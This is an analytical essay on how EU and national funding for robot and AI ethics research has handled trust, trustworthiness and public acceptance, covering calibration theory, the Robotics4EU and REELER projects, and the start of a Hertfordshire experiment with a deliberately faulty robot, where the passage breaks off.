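# Trust-building and trustworthiness in publicly funded research on robot and AI ethics

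## What trust, trustworthiness and acceptance mean

Since about 2000, the European Union and several national governments have paid philosophers, lawyers, psychologists and engineers to study the ethics of robots and artificial intelligence (AI). Most of the EU's money comes through its multi-year research framework programmes: FP7 (2007–2013), Horizon 2020 (2014–2020) and Horizon Europe (2021–2027). Officials have often justified the spending by arguing that people will not use these systems unless they trust them. Critics reply that research funded for this reason tends to persuade people to accept a technology, when it should find out whether the technology deserves their trust. Judging that dispute requires distinguishing trust, trustworthiness and acceptance, which policy documents and a fair number of research papers conflate.

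Suppose a care home leases a robot that reminds residents to take their tablets, fetches small things and chats. The residents like it and have given it a name, and most say in a survey that they trust it. But the robot gets about three reminders in ten wrong. A researcher using questionnaires would report a success and one comparing the robot's log with the medication charts would report a hazard, though both would have measured correctly.

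### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on someone or something at some risk. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) report in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* that psychologists usually define it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. Risk is essential to trust. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) hold in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that the question of trust does not arise where a user has nothing to lose, so an experimenter who asks people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness. A resident who enjoys chatting with the robot risks little compared with one who swallows the tablet it names.

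Trustworthiness consists of the qualities of a system, or of the people behind it, that give good reason to trust it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property. Either can exist without the other. Everett and colleagues therefore distinguish actual from perceived trustworthiness. They argue that engineers may be able to build a safe and reliable system but cannot program other people's impressions of it, which people form from very few cues.

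In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* (2013), the philosopher Onora O'Neill called more trust a stupid aim. She would aim for more trust in the trustworthy and none in the untrustworthy. The savers who gave their money to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, for example, had too much trust. On her account, placing trust well requires judging whether the other party is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. An institution cannot rebuild trust directly, because other people give or withhold it. It can only be trustworthy and give outsiders evidence they can use.

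O'Neill had already applied the same reasoning to opinion polls in a lecture on auditing, *What makes a Good Auditor?*. In a British poll of 2007, 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said so of journalists. Such figures record attitudes, which people can hold whatever the evidence: some parents distrusted the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella, while professional investors trusted Madoff. She concluded that polls give no useful evidence about trustworthiness. She thought research on whether a given system of accountability makes people behave better would be more valuable than surveys of public trust, but far harder to do. In the lecture she says that polls generally show trust falling, while in the 2013 talk she finds little sign of a fall. This discrepancy doesn't affect her argument, which is about what polls can show.

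She was writing about people and institutions, so honesty has to be reinterpreted before it can apply to a machine. *Technikvertrauen* (Weydner-Volkmann, 2021), a German article on how to assess technology, discusses devices that work well but act against their owner's interests, because the manufacturer has built in a secret means of access or an attacker has taken control. A care robot that always gave a resident their tablets but also sent bedroom recordings to an advertiser would be highly reliable, yet it would not deserve the resident's trust.

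Trusting someone also means trusting them to do something in particular. O'Neill remarks that if a pollster asks whether you trust schoolteachers, the sensible answer is "To do what?" She might trust a certain teacher to teach small children to read but not to drive the school minibus. *The trustification of AI* (Bareis, 2024) gives the form that philosophers commonly use: B is trustworthy for A with regard to x. In the care home, the robot (B) may be trustworthy for a sharp-eyed resident (A) with regard to fetching a cardigan (x). The same robot is not trustworthy with regard to medication for a resident with dementia who cannot check the label. Jacovi and colleagues call x a contract and insist that anyone who discusses trust in an AI system state the contract, because a system may keep one (accuracy, say) and break another (privacy). Policy often does not specify these terms, and Bareis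 finds no definition of trust anywhere in the EU's regulatory framework for AI.

Reliance is different again because it is behaviour. A person relies on a system by acting on its output or leaving the task to it. In *Trust in automation*, a widely cited review, Lee and See (2004) treat trust as the attitude and reliance as the act, and workload, time pressure and self-confidence affect whether one leads to the other. An operator may trust a machine but lack the time to switch it on. Everett and colleagues describe studies in which people say they trust an AI system but do not use it, and a cross-cultural study in which people reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, yet changed their judgements about equally on the advice of either. Philosophers distinguish trust from reliance differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone whose friend lets them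 down may feel betrayed, whereas someone whose alarm clock breaks is only disappointed, and some philosophers infer that people can rely on machines but never trust them. In the care home, a researcher can measure reliance from the robot's log and trust with a questionnaire, but also needs the medication charts to learn whether either is warranted.

### Calibration and warranted trust

Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. They were concerned with the accidents and waste that poor calibration can cause. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Researchers can observe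 reliance more easily than trust, so in practice calibration is the match between how much people rely on a system and how well it performs.

On a graph with capability along the bottom and trust up the side, good calibration is the diagonal. Overtrust, the area above the diagonal, means relying on a system more than its performance justifies, and researchers have since looked for it in experiments with robots. Distrust is the area below, and people who distrust a good system lose its benefits. Problems can remain even when a group's average trust falls on the diagonal, so Lee and See add two refinements. Resolution is how precisely differences in trust reflect differences in capability; when it is poor, a large drop in the robot's performance hardly changes the residents' trust. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. Residents whose trust was specific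 would let the robot fetch cardigans but would check its tablets.

Trust can match a system's trustworthiness by luck. Jacovi and colleagues therefore define warranted trust as trust that is caused by the system's trustworthiness and would change if someone changed the system's real quality. Their example is a user who trusts a prediction model because it has a polished interface. Projects with large budgets tend to produce both polished interfaces and good models, so the interface is a fair sign of quality. But the user would go on trusting the model if somebody secretly spoiled it, so the trust is unwarranted, even if the model is excellent and the user comes to no harm. They also cite a medical case in which an interface could raise doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy.

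Under this definition, researchers can test how much of people's trust is warranted by measuring it, making the system better or worse, and measuring it again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted. The test would be awkward to run in a care home, since researchers would have to make a robot worse on purpose and give residents time to notice. Passing it also wouldn't show that trust is well calibrated, because the definition requires only that trust respond to quality, and the response can be far too small. If the robot's error rate doubled and residents trusted it very slightly less, their trust would be partly warranted but badly calibrated.

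### Acceptance and acceptability

Acceptance means that people use or tolerate a technology. Researchers sometimes observe people using the technology but more often measure acceptance with surveys. The standard framework is the Technology Acceptance Model, which Fred Davis published in 1989. In the original model, whether a person intends to use a technology depends on how useful and how easy to use they believe it is. Respondents rate statements about each belief, and researchers estimate how well those ratings predict the stated intention. Later versions add attitude, social norms and enjoyment.

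*Trust in AI and Its Role in the Acceptance of AI Technologies* (Choung, David and Ross, 2022) adds trust to a model of technology acceptance. It reports two surveys, one of college students about voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa, and one of a representative sample of Americans about smart technologies in general. In both, people who trusted the technology more had a stronger intention to use it. The link was mostly indirect, through finding the technology more useful and feeling better about it. Trust in how well the technology functions had a larger total effect than trust in its human-like qualities. Because the surveys relied on self-reports, they show that reported trust and reported willingness go together, but not whether the assistants had earned the trust. It is also uncertain whether trust comes before adoption. *Dis/Trust and data-driven technologies* (Duenas-Cid and Calzati,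 2023) finds that some researchers describe trust as a precondition for adopting a technology and others as a consequence.

Many researchers studying robots that look after older people use the Almere model, which Heerink and colleagues (2010) set out in *Assessing acceptance of assistive social agent technology by older adults*. It extends a successor of Davis's model by adding variables about social interaction to those about usefulness and ease of use. A related paper by Heerink, Kröse and colleagues, whose work was partly funded by the EU's sixth framework programme, explains that the older models were developed around productivity software and usually leave out enjoyment, which seems crucial for systems that people use for pleasure. A lonely resident, for example, may well keep a robot for its company.

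Even a careful questionnaire of this kind cannot measure how often a robot fails. *The Influence of Social Presence on Acceptance of a Companion Robot* (Heerink, Kröse and colleagues, 2008) reports that the "nursebot" Pearl, an early robot for elder care, could in principle give advanced assistance, but the researchers who tried it with users only simulated its functions. Simulation is a reasonable way to test a design early, but an acceptance score from such a session would record how people respond to a robot that appears to work.

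Acceptability is whether people ought to accept a technology, and it is judged by reasons rather than by how many people accept it. Weydner-Volkmann argues that if acceptance alone made a technology legitimate, there would be no objection to winning that acceptance with a misleading, emotional advertising campaign and false information. He still gives some democratic weight to the agreement of the people a technology affects, and holds that experts who declare its risks reasonable owe those people reasons a layperson can follow. In his view, well-founded trust could help where laypeople cannot check the risks themselves, because they can rationally take an expert's word.

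There are decent reasons to study acceptance. A robot that gives the right reminder 99 times in 100 is no help if nobody uses it, and residents who refuse to use a machine sometimes know something about it that the engineers do not. But studying acceptance becomes a problem when researchers make a higher score the goal. In *Rethinking Trust in Social Robotics*, Carli and Najjar (2021) call this the "no trust-no use" approach and describe it as dominant in their field. They object that researchers in human-robot interaction, the study of how people behave with robots and respond to them, tend to treat trust and trustworthiness as the same thing, although a user may distrust a robot that meets every technical standard of reliability and trust one that does not. They recommend that researchers look for the minimum trust a robot needs to do its work, and otherwise improve the robot.

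### A worked example

Suppose the robot in the care home gives 1,000 reminders and is right 70% of the time, so 300 reminders are wrong. Residents rely on it 60% of the time. If they cannot tell right reminders from wrong ones, they follow both at the same rate, so they follow 180 of the 300 errors. Under this assumption, with N uses, accuracy p and reliance r, people follow N × (1 − p) × r errors.

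The managers can now run a friendly campaign, with posters and a demonstration over tea, that raises reliance to 95%. Or they can instead pay an engineer to raise the robot's accuracy to 90% and tell nobody, so that reliance stays at 60%.

| | Accuracy | Reliance | Errors followed | Correct reminders followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot as delivered | 70% | 60% | 180 | 420 |
| After the campaign | 70% | 95% | 285 | 665 |
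| After the repair | 90% | 60% | 60 | 540 |

Only the campaign raises an acceptance score, because only it changes how many people use the robot or say they would. The repair removes two thirds of the harm but does not change the score. The repair is also a rough version of the test for warranted trust. The robot became much better and the residents' reliance on it did not change, which suggests that their trust never rested on its performance.

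The campaign leads residents to follow 245 more correct reminders and 105 more mistaken ones, so it does good on balance if following a mistaken reminder does less than two and a third times as much harm as following a correct one does good. That is probably true for cardigans but probably false for heart tablets, and the managers cannot know which case they are in without looking at x.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption about reliance. If residents could tell correct reminders from incorrect ones, all 600 reminders they follow could be among the 700 correct ones, so they would follow none of the incorrect ones. Their acceptance score would still be the same as that of the residents who follow 180 incorrect reminders.

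### How a funder shapes the research

What a funder asks for partly determines which of these numbers a research team collects. In the EU's programmes, the European Commission consults the member states and then draws up a work programme, which lists the topics it will pay for over the next year or two. Under the work programme, it publishes calls for proposals that state the topic, the budget and the expected results. In Horizon 2020, each topic had a section headed "expected impact", where officials described the change they hoped the research would bring about. Horizon Europe divides this into the outcomes expected of the projects under a topic and the wider impacts expected in the longer run.

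Outside experts then score each proposal from 0 to 5 on its excellence, its impact and the quality of its work plan. A proposal normally needs at least 3 on each criterion and 10 out of 15 overall, and the Commission funds proposals in order of rank until the topic's budget runs out. Under impact, the experts judge how credible the applicants' route to the expected results is, so an applicant who ignores that passage loses points even if the science is good.

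Officials might write in a funding topic on care robots that they expect "greater acceptance among older users". A team that plans to give out the Almere questionnaire, which measures acceptance, before and after a trial could easily write the impact section of its proposal. A team that plans to compare robot logs with medication charts would have to justify its study's impact, because it might find that residents should rely on the robot less. If the officials had instead written that they expected "reliance that matches performance", the same experts using the same scoring sheet would have reason to prefer the second team's proposal. The wording of a topic can therefore favour one study over another without anyone telling researchers what to find.

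Researchers have influence too. They sit on the groups that advise the Commission, lobby for topics and interpret vague wording generously once they have the grant. Applicants for some public funding can also choose their own topics. The European Research Council, which the EU funds through the same framework programmes, selects projects on excellence alone.

Selected teams sign a grant agreement with a work plan attached. The plan lists deliverables, the reports, datasets, software or guidelines due by set dates, and the Commission's staff check progress against it before making further payments. Deliverables are good evidence of what a project did but weaker evidence of what its researchers came to think was worth doing, since a team that promised an acceptance survey for month 18 will usually deliver one even if it has come to doubt by month 12 that the question is worth asking.

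The type of grant also affects what a project can fairly be expected to produce. A research grant, which the EU calls a research and innovation action, pays for new knowledge or for testing whether a new technology is feasible, so it should lead to experiments, prototypes or field trials. A coordination grant, formally a coordination and support action, pays for networks, workshops, roadmaps, work on standards, policy advice and public communication. A coordination project that brings people together to discuss trustworthy robots but never tests one has done what its funder paid for, but its budget should not count as government spending on finding out whether robots deserve trust.

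## Robot ethics in EU research programmes, 2000 to 2024

### Genetically modified crops and the deficit model

Genetically modified (GM) soya from the United States began arriving in European ports in 1996. Regulators had judged the technology safe, but campaigners protested, supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own-brand food, and the EU approved no new GM crops from 1998 to 2004. Officials planning research on later technologies, including nanotechnology, wanted to learn what people thought of a product before it went on sale and, if possible, to prevent another public rejection.

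Many scientists and officials put the refusal down to ignorance, but knowledge of science is only weakly related to attitudes towards it. Sociologists call their explanation the deficit model: people object because they lack knowledge, so teaching them the science should bring them round. A 1990s result from Eurobarometer, the Commission's regular opinion poll, seemed to support it. Only about a third of Europeans correctly rejected the statement that ordinary tomatoes contain no genes while modified ones do. But ignorance explains opposition only if people who know more object less. Nick Allum and colleagues, who pooled 193 surveys from 40 countries in 2008, found just a small positive correlation between knowing scientific facts and having a favourable attitude to science.

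The British sociologist Brian Wynne had studied a case in which people distrusted experts for good reasons. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, rain carried radioactive caesium onto the hills of Cumbria in north-west England, and the government stopped farmers there from selling their sheep. Official scientists expected the ban to last three weeks because they had relied on how caesium behaves in clay. In the acid, peaty soil of the hills, grass could still take up the caesium, and some farms remained under restrictions until 2012. The farmers came to distrust the experts after seeing this prediction fail and watching scientists run an experiment on hill sheep in fenced plots, where any of the farmers could have predicted that the animals would do badly.

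In *Public Engagement as a Means of Restoring Public Trust in Science* (2006), Wynne argued that institutions had publicly given up the deficit model but then rebuilt it around a lack of trust instead of a lack of knowledge. They replaced lectures with consultations that they hoped would restore trust. These consultations usually dealt with risk, although people often wanted to know who had decided that the technology was needed and who would profit from it. Wynne added that anyone who consults people to win their trust is trying to manage their response, and that people who notice this have a reason to withhold that trust. His criticism suggests judging a consultation about robots by whether an objection can change or stop the robot.

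### From EURON to the 2017 resolution

Robot ethics entered the EU's programmes through roboticists, who set up the European Robotics Research Network (EURON) with EU money in 2000 to promote research, education and the transfer of technology to industry. A group led by the Italian roboticist Gianmarco Veruggio produced the network's roboethics roadmap in 2006. In *From EU Robotics and AI Governance to HRI Research*, Jesse de Pagter (2023) traces the history of the EU's robot policy and describes EURON's work on ethics as an attempt to start from Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics and classify the problems that might arise. The classification already covered reliability, predictability, safety, security and the ability to trace what a robot had done, all of which bear on trustworthiness.

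In 2005, manufacturers took the lead in the European Robotics Platform (EUROP), which aimed to make the EU more competitive in robotics. The Sant'Anna School of Advanced Studies in Pisa later coordinated RoboLaw (2012–2014), a legal research project under FP7. Its researchers examined self-driving cars, surgical robots, prostheses and care robots, and gave the Commission guidelines on regulating them, including on who should pay when a machine causes harm.

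In 2014 the Commission and the robotics industry formed a partnership called SPARC, to which the Commission committed up to €700 million. Anne Bajart's *Ethical and Societal issues in robotics*, a set of slides from her time as a Commission officer for robotics research, outlined a call for coordination projects to support the partnership, with a deadline in April 2015. The projects' tasks included ethical, legal, societal and economic issues, networking, education, standardisation, robot competitions and public awareness. A single team could thus be asked both to examine the ethics of robots and to publicise robots. Another slide listed open questions about robots, including "Will a robot take my job?" Bajart added in brackets that many recent studies show that robots create jobs. This may have been correct, but it treats a worry about jobs as a lack of knowledge.

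The same slides contained a more independent plan. Bajart proposed "sister projects", each with a grant of €300,000 to €500,000, in which social scientists would work alongside technical projects. The social scientists would uncover implicit biases in the technical research, suggest other ways of framing it and ask the engineers difficult questions. The Commission was therefore considering using social science both to help the robotics industry with the public and to question the industry's assumptions.

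Officials had some reason to consider public opinion. Eurobarometer surveys found that the share of Europeans with a positive view of robots fell from 70% in 2012 to 64% in 2014 and 61% in 2017, though the 2017 survey asked about robots and AI together. Even in 2012, when 70% viewed robots positively, 60% wanted to ban them from caring for children, elderly people and disabled people. This supports O'Neill's point that a general question about trust needs the reply "To do what?" *Public perception of socially assistive robots for healthcare in the EU* reports a later survey by researchers working for the Commission, in which 1,092 Europeans said which functions of a care robot they would support and which they considered a threat to its trustworthiness. Designers can use these answers because they concern specific functions of the robot.

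On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament voted by 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions, to ask the Commission for civil-law rules on robotics. The resolution set out ethical principles on physical harm, liberty, privacy and manipulation, called for fair access to robots in care, and gave ethics committees a large role in assessing research. Most of the debate was about a short paragraph suggesting that the most sophisticated autonomous robots might one day become "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they cause. In 2018, 156 experts in AI and robotics rejected the idea in an open letter because they thought it was legally and ethically inappropriate and that Parliament had overestimated what robots could do.

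According to de Pagter, ethics was marginal in the EU's robot policy before 2015 and became a policy problem with the resolution. De Pagter reads the policy documents as a narrative in which officials turn a vague worry into something policy can solve. In this narrative, ethics lets officials prepare for harms from machines whose future is unknown, and it has "an important function for managing public trust". New technologies attract attention long before anyone knows what they will do, and officials can build trust over the long run if they are seen to be dealing with job losses, gaps in the law and the effect of robots on intimate relationships. Governments had done the same with biomedicine and nanotechnology, and the practice goes back to the 1970s in the United States and the 1980s in the EU.

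De Pagter collects the common criticisms of this narrative: that the principles are abstract and lack force, that experts have taken over a debate which belongs to the public, and that ethics has become a big business that helps companies make harmful projects look acceptable. De Pagter still wants to keep the narrative, and asks researchers in human-robot interaction to give it substance by improving ethical assessments and designing robots around stated values. Policy documents can show that officials connected ethics with trust, but not how those officials would have responded to a finding that a robot deserved no trust. The documents also seldom mention what happened to any particular machine. After 2018, the HLEG's guidelines gave officials a standard vocabulary for the subject. The projects those officials funded are better evidence of how the connection between ethics and trust worked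 in practice.

### Robotics4EU

The full name of Robotics4EU was Robotics with and for Society – Boosting Widespread Adoption of Robotics in Europe. According to its entry in CORDIS, the Commission's public database of research projects, it ran from January 2021 to March 2024 and cost €2,998,937.50, all paid by the EU. The funding was a coordination grant from the industrial leadership part of Horizon 2020. Civitta, a consultancy in Estonia, led the project. Its partners included LNE, the French national testing laboratory; the Danish Board of Technology, which specialises in consulting citizens; and the Norwegian University of Science and Technology.

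CORDIS's *Societal acceptance of AI-based robotics* gives the aim of Robotics4EU as "a more widespread adoption" of robots in healthcare, the inspection and maintenance of infrastructure, food production and flexible manufacturing. The plan was that developers would apply principles of responsible robotics, society would therefore accept their robots, and adoption would follow. A team can take responsibility seriously within such a plan, but the plan makes responsible behaviour a means to adoption, and a finding that some robot should stay in the laboratory would not have advanced the stated aim. Anastasiia Nestrogaeva (2022), a consultant at Civitta, also described Robotics4EU as a project that advocates wider adoption in *Robots: friends and enemies?*, her account of one of the workshops.

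The Robotics4EU team began by gathering 1,232 survey responses from policymakers, roboticists and members of the public in 15 countries, and holding 60 interviews, to find out what was holding robots back. The interim report it filed with CORDIS lists unemployment, safety, surveillance, unharmonised regulation and a lack of education as the top concerns. But the people consulted generally thought that the first obstacle was the immaturity of the technology. In their view, robots should first prove useful and efficient, and developers should then make sure that they do not harm the user's safety or privacy. This was awkward for a project that Lucas de Bont, who coordinated its last phase, describes in CORDIS's *Ethical innovation could turn scepticism into acceptance in robotics* as the first to look strictly at non-technical barriers.

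Next, in October and November 2021, 742 citizens in 12 countries, mostly in the EU, met in 141 groups of four to nine. They watched videos of robots, looked at pictures, discussed them and answered questions. Smith's *Paranoid about androids*, an article for a robotics magazine, gives preliminary results: 75% of participants felt positive about robots at the start and 63% at the end. Mette Vinggaard Hellerung of the Danish Board of Technology, which analysed the answers, was not surprised by the drop, because the organisers had asked people to reflect on possible harms.

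Under the deficit model, the discussions should have made people more favourable to robots. The fall from 75% to 63% is only weak evidence against the model, because there was no comparison group and the questions pointed people towards harms. Nor can anyone say which figure was better, because participants were judging robots in general and nobody compared their answers with the performance of a particular robot. Still, the organisers deserve credit for running a consultation that could produce a result their funder would not have wanted, and for telling a journalist about it. The interim report that followed describes participants as "generally positive" and gives no before and after figures.

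Some participants raised the questions that Wynne says consultations leave out. More than three quarters thought that engineers and designers should be accountable for what they create. A Slovak participant distrusted the corporations that make robots more than the robots themselves. Sixty percent expected more inequality if robots could do many of the jobs people do now. A Danish participant said, with some irony, that the group had learned that "the EU would like to manipulate us into liking them". This was fairly close to the objective in the grant agreement, to which the participant had no access.

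A second consultation in 2022 was much more useful because it dealt with real products. The team chose 11 robots that were in development or had just reached the market, including one that takes throat swabs, a humanoid that assists medical staff and a machine that protects crops. It asked the public about them in an online survey, and 1,045 people from 35 countries replied. Robohub's *Have a say on these robotics solutions before they enter the market* (2022), the invitation to take part, promised that the answers would go directly to the companies, which would use them to develop the robots further. Robotics4EU's *Charting the Course*, a retrospective by de Bont, describes the same exercise as "validating 11 robotics business ideas". Developers and users also attended four workshops, one for each sector, where they played a board game that raised awkward questions about a robot. Seventeen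 online workshops covered ethics, law and similar subjects. In all, 1,019 people attended the project's workshops.

Public relations took up a fair part of the work. The team built a virtual-reality exhibition of what it called the most outstanding robots in Europe, and offered companies "increased exposure" if they took part. Of the 30 deliverables CORDIS lists among the project's results, seven are communication plans, project stationery, or reports on communication, networking and the exhibition.

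### What the maturity tool asks of a robot

The most lasting product of Robotics4EU was a tool for assessing robots, developed by LNE. The team first called it the Maturity Assessment Model and later the Responsible Robotics Compass, or RoboCompass. In the interim report, the team wrote that the model would estimate how far a robot "is ready to be accepted by society at large". The score also had to "limit negative impacts on companies" and act as a reward, so that as many firms as possible would use it. This condition is understandable, because firms are unlikely to use a voluntary tool they dislike, but it means the score cannot do much to warn buyers.

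Agnes Delaborde of LNE told Smith that maturity would involve legal compliance, safety, lack of bias and efficiency. One of the first items she mentioned was a set of questions about how likely a given robot is to cost people their jobs. The finished tool has five headings, which Digital Health Uptake's *Responsible Robotics Compass (RoboCompass)* describes:

| Heading | What the developer assesses |
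|---|---|
| Socio-economic | Effects of the robot on society and the economy |
| Human experience | Effects on people's well-being and trust, at work or in public |
| Environment | The robot's ecological footprint over its whole life |
| Legal | Risk of legal trouble over accountability, governance and compliance |
| Data | How the robot collects, manages and uses data |

Developers choose which headings matter most for their customers and go through a checklist on each. The tool scores the level of risk separately from the steps developers have taken to reduce it, and produces a report with recommendations. Robotics4EU's *RoboCompass 3.0* (2024) announced the third and last version, which has separate questions for each of the four sectors. Its scoring also accounts for how close the robot is to the market, because some risks have a greater impact and are harder to correct once a system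 is ready for production. Anyone can propose new checklists, and the team adopted four new recommendations within a week of one industry forum.

A small firm that has never thought about data protection would probably learn something from RoboCompass. However, none of its five headings covers how well the robot does its job, because the team designed the tool for the "non-technological aspects". A care-home robot that gets three reminders in ten wrong could still have a good privacy policy, a small carbon footprint and contented residents. Its makers would also be assessing their own robot. *Be a part of the RoboCompass testing and shape the future* (Kalouguine and Martinheira, 2023), the newsletter that invited firms to test the tool, calls it a way to assess the acceptability of robots and in the next paragraph refers to aspects that affect their acceptance, as if the two were the same.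 A checklist of risks and precautions can help someone judge whether a robot is acceptable, but estimating whether society is ready to accept it means forecasting public opinion.

The trials were brief. The European Robotics Forum's *Piloting a Maturity Assessment Model for Robotics in Europe* reports that the programme for the March 2023 forum set aside 40 minutes for small groups to apply the model to robots from other EU projects, including farming and manufacturing robots. The team hoped to have around 40 robotics companies using the tool by March 2024. The project's published results do not show whether robots with good scores went on to cause less harm or whether independent assessors agreed with the developers' answers, which a validation study would have checked.

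Robotics4EU ended with advice to governments in its *Responsible Robotics Advocacy Report* (2024), which recommends an EU expert group on regulation, better methods for testing robots, and specialists in ethics and law on publicly funded robotics projects. These measures would help make robots more trustworthy. The report also recommends outreach campaigns to tackle "fears and misconceptions". This returns to the deficit model, although the same passage calls for realistic expectations and attention to what citizens want.

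### REELER

REELER (Responsible Ethical Learning with Robotics) had started four years earlier, in January 2017, and ran for three years on a research grant. Cathrine Hasse, an anthropologist at Aarhus University, coordinated it with partners in Italy, Britain and Germany. Its plan resembled those of Bajart's sister projects. Social scientists would study the people who build robots, identify where their vision of the future differed from everyone else's needs, and propose what CORDIS's *REELER* calls "radical changes in current robot design procedures". The proposal did promise acceptance, though unusually it meant engineers' acceptance of social science.

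The researchers carried out 11 case studies, each of one type of robot, in 13 European countries. The team's final report, CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, lists 160 interviews, while the team's slides for policymakers give a figure of 177 people. Some interviews may have involved more than one person. Hasse (2019), in *The multi-variation approach*, uses an invented example, a bricklaying robot from Spain, to explain how a case study worked. The researchers would visit the laboratory in Spain and the partners in other countries who made the mobile base or the user interface, and would interview the local bricklayers who had tested the robot. Then they would look for people whom the makers had not considered, such as trade unions, builders in countries with different working habits, and people who train construction workers.

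Eleven cases cannot represent all of European robotics, and the researchers learned only a limited amount about each machine. Hasse responds that they chose cases that differed as much as possible. If the same behaviour appears among makers of harvesting robots and classroom robots, in different countries and under different kinds of funding, one laboratory's habits are unlikely to explain it. This reasoning can establish that a pattern is widespread, but not how common it is. Outsiders also cannot check the pattern case by case, because the companies admitted the researchers only under strict non-disclosure agreements.

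Across countries and types of robot, makers presented their machines as more finished and capable than they were. Public videos showed robots working side by side with people, although the researchers had seen that the robots were far from doing so smoothly. Media reports described industrial robots as autonomous although they needed a great deal of maintenance. Hasse expects people who see such material to be disappointed by the real machines.

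This finding matters for every survey in this history. Most Eurobarometer respondents had little experience of robots outside a factory, and citizens in the Robotics4EU meetings formed their views partly from videos. If makers habitually present their machines as better than they are, favourable answers may be a response to that image, and trust built on it would be unwarranted. The finding may also help explain Parliament's proposal for electronic persons, which the 156 experts thought rested on an exaggerated idea of robots. REELER's researchers similarly asked policymakers whether they were making policy for an imagined world.

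Makers also designed for people like themselves. The researchers found a bricklaying system built around the size of a typical man's hand. They also found robots that their makers believed would work anywhere but that suited only places close to home, because buildings, healthcare and labour rules vary across Europe. Designers of hospital robots considered patients but overlooked nurses. In CORDIS's *Analysing impact of robotics on daily working life*, Hasse gives the example of a robotic exoskeleton that somebody has to strap onto the patient. REELER's *Policy Recommendations for Responsible Robotics*, the slides for policymakers, describes an "inner circle" of developers, funders, regulators and expert buyers who decide what a robot will be like. People outside the circle may then refuse to use the robot or even sabotage it. REELER attributes this resistance to the design. Under the deficit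 model, it would be attributed to a fault in the users.

The researchers recommended that engineers consult a wider group early on, including people who will never touch the robot but may lose work because of it. They also proposed a new profession of "alignment experts", trained in both social science and robotics, who would find out what affected people need and tell the designers. For everyday use, they offered guidelines, a board game about design, and meetings called mini-publics, where nurses or factory workers talk to developers and decision-makers. In another exercise, developers act out a scene as a user, such as an old person in a care home. The team found that acting worked well but admitted that it was not easy to learn. Its economists separately built a computer model of how robots affect jobs and wages, which policymakers could use to test a robot tax or a basic income.

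REELER's final report says that closeness to human needs matters from "both ethical and market standpoints", and a robot that nurses find acceptable will presumably sell better. But REELER recommends that engineers make changes before users do, which is roughly what Wynne had asked of scientific institutions.

### The case for funding acceptance, and what happened to the robots

The funders' argument has merit, because people can be harmed when useful machines go unused. After the Morandi bridge in Genoa collapsed in 2018, engineers fitted its replacement with robots that inspect the structure for anomalies, work that is dangerous for people and easy to neglect. If unfounded distrust kept such machines off bridges, persuading people to accept them would save lives. A factsheet by the Robotics4EU team, quoted in CORDIS's *AI robots in our lives*, adds that the most promising technologies will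 go unused if their makers ignore ethical concerns or a diverse public. On this view, firms that want their products accepted have a motive to behave well. The Danish Board of Technology's *Robotics4EU* argues that society should face the dilemmas before they grow too big, and that companies can still adjust a product if they hear from citizens early.

Consultation of this kind can work. *Co-creation of an assistive robot for independent living* (Fiorini, Tabeau and colleagues, 2019) describes three sessions with a total of 102 people. The researchers used the participants' comments to refine the design of the robot, ASTRO, before evaluating the final prototype. Because the same researchers heard the comments and refined the robot, a complaint could lead directly to a change in it.

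The argument for spending money on acceptance holds only if distrust is a main reason people do not use robots and that distrust is mistaken. The first condition is doubtful for bridge inspection, since a bridge's owner can buy a robot whatever drivers think of it. For social robots, there is a simpler explanation for why people do not use them. Alves-Oliveira, Orr and colleagues (2022) observe in *Connecting the Dots of Social Robot Design From Interviews With Robot Creators* that these robots interact successfully with people only in controlled environments, and that both the products and the companies behind them tend to be short-lived. The people whom Robotics4EU surveyed also put immature technology first, and REELER found makers overstating what their robots could do. Where a robot does not yet work well, reluctance to use it reflects well-calibrated trust, and a campaign to overcome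 that reluctance would produce overtrust.

Neither project names a robot that was changed because of its work, and neither advised against a robot. Robotics4EU was better placed to do so, with 11 identifiable products, the views of 1,045 people on them and direct contact with the manufacturers. Yet the results in its closing retrospective are numbers of participants, workshops and tools, and none of its deliverables is described as recording what a company did with the feedback. REELER's final report claims that the project raised awareness among roboticists. The project's most concrete effect on industry is that a large German technology firm, which Hasse does not name, adopted the acting exercise. The non-disclosure agreements would have made it hard to report changes to a robot, and even harder to say publicly that a particular robot was a bad idea.

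Companies may have altered their robots without telling anybody, so the absence of reported changes does not prove that the consultations had no effect. Robotics4EU also has a partial excuse, since the Commission paid it to coordinate and not to test. But the team could have gone back to the manufacturers with little effort and asked what they had changed, because the project still had eighteen months left when the survey of the 11 robots opened in September 2022.

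## Experiments on whether people trust robots too much

Surveys mostly ask about robots in general, but an experimenter can put people in a room with a particular robot, make it work well for some and badly for others, and see whether the two groups treat it differently. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes this as a typical way to test whether trust in an AI tool is warranted. Two publicly funded teams, in Hertfordshire and the US state of Georgia, ran early versions of the test with robots.

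### A faulty robot in a friend's house

In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (2015), Salem, Lakatos and colleagues describe an experiment in the Robot House, a realistic home that the University of Hertfordshire uses for research. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder, paid for it through the Trustworthy Robotic Assistants project. Forty people aged 19 to 60 came one at a time, supposedly to make lunch with a friend, but the friend was out and the friend's robot received them. With some participants the robot carried out their choices correctly and drove smoothly, while with others it got a choice wrong and occasionally set off in the wrong direction.

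The robot then made four odd requests. It asked the guest to throw away a pile of unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, and pick up the friend's laptop and look up a recipe. Finally, it gave the guest the password to the friend's account.

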